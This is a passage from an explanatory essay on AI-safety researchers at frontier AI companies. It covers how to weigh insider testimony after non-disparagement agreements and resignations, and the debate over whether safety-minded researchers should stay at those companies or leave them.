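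Insiders' silence is also hard to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that they had signed. Confidentiality also kept many people out of Ali and colleagues' study. Current employees may stay quiet because they own shares that a public complaint would hurt, or because they like their colleagues. Some, such as Hubinger and Marks, criticize their industry anyway, though Marks stressed that he was speaking for himself.

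Insider accounts can also be vague. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. He may have had an overruled safety finding in mind, or something unrelated to any release.

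The most useful testimony therefore describes a particular event that the speaker saw and someone else could confirm. Robinson's account of the two and a half hours is a good example. Coxon's admission that he had seen no compromise at Anthropic also deserves some weight, because it weakened his own case.

### Whether safety-minded people should stay

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argued in 2024 that some jobs at frontier companies are among the best for reducing risks from AI. Researchers there have access to stronger models, more computing power and the people who make decisions. But the organization thought that most jobs at these companies speed up the development of dangerous systems, and its overall verdict was "it's complicated." It based its view partly on surveys of people it considered experts, so the evidence is mainly informed opinion. It also warned readers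 not to take a job mainly in the hope of changing a company's culture.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Coxon had asked researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

Release records give some support to the case for alignment researchers staying at AI companies. Their tests probably led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and researchers at Anthropic developed training used on every new Claude model since Opus 4.5. People who favor leaving can point to the dissolved teams and the reported failure to give the Superalignment team its allotted computing power. Both sides can cite learning from human feedback, an alignment method that also helped sell products.

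A Lawfare article on the 2024 departures argues that if people believe AI could be catastrophic and still resign, giving up a chance to make it safer from inside, they must have concluded that OpenAI no longer supports the work. It also considers whether they were insincere or the company no longer needed the team. But people can leave because they expect to achieve more elsewhere, as Leike did when he continued his alignment research at Anthropic. Bengio's advice would also rule out that move.

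Researchers who leave a company can later return. Paul Christiano, who helped develop learning from human feedback at OpenAI and later left, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. According to 华尔街见闻, he also joined its safety and security committee, which can give final approval to safety decisions. He may have more influence there than he had as a researcher, if staff bring him their findings.

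Nobody knows what would have happened if particular people had stayed or gone. A company can usually replace one researcher, perhaps with someone less willing to object. Replacing fifty at once would be much harder, and fear of mass departures may have contributed to OpenAI's August pause. Losing the people who run alignment tests would delay a launch if the company's rules forbid release until the tests are done, but if the rules only ask executives to consider whatever results exist, the launch could go ahead with fewer results.
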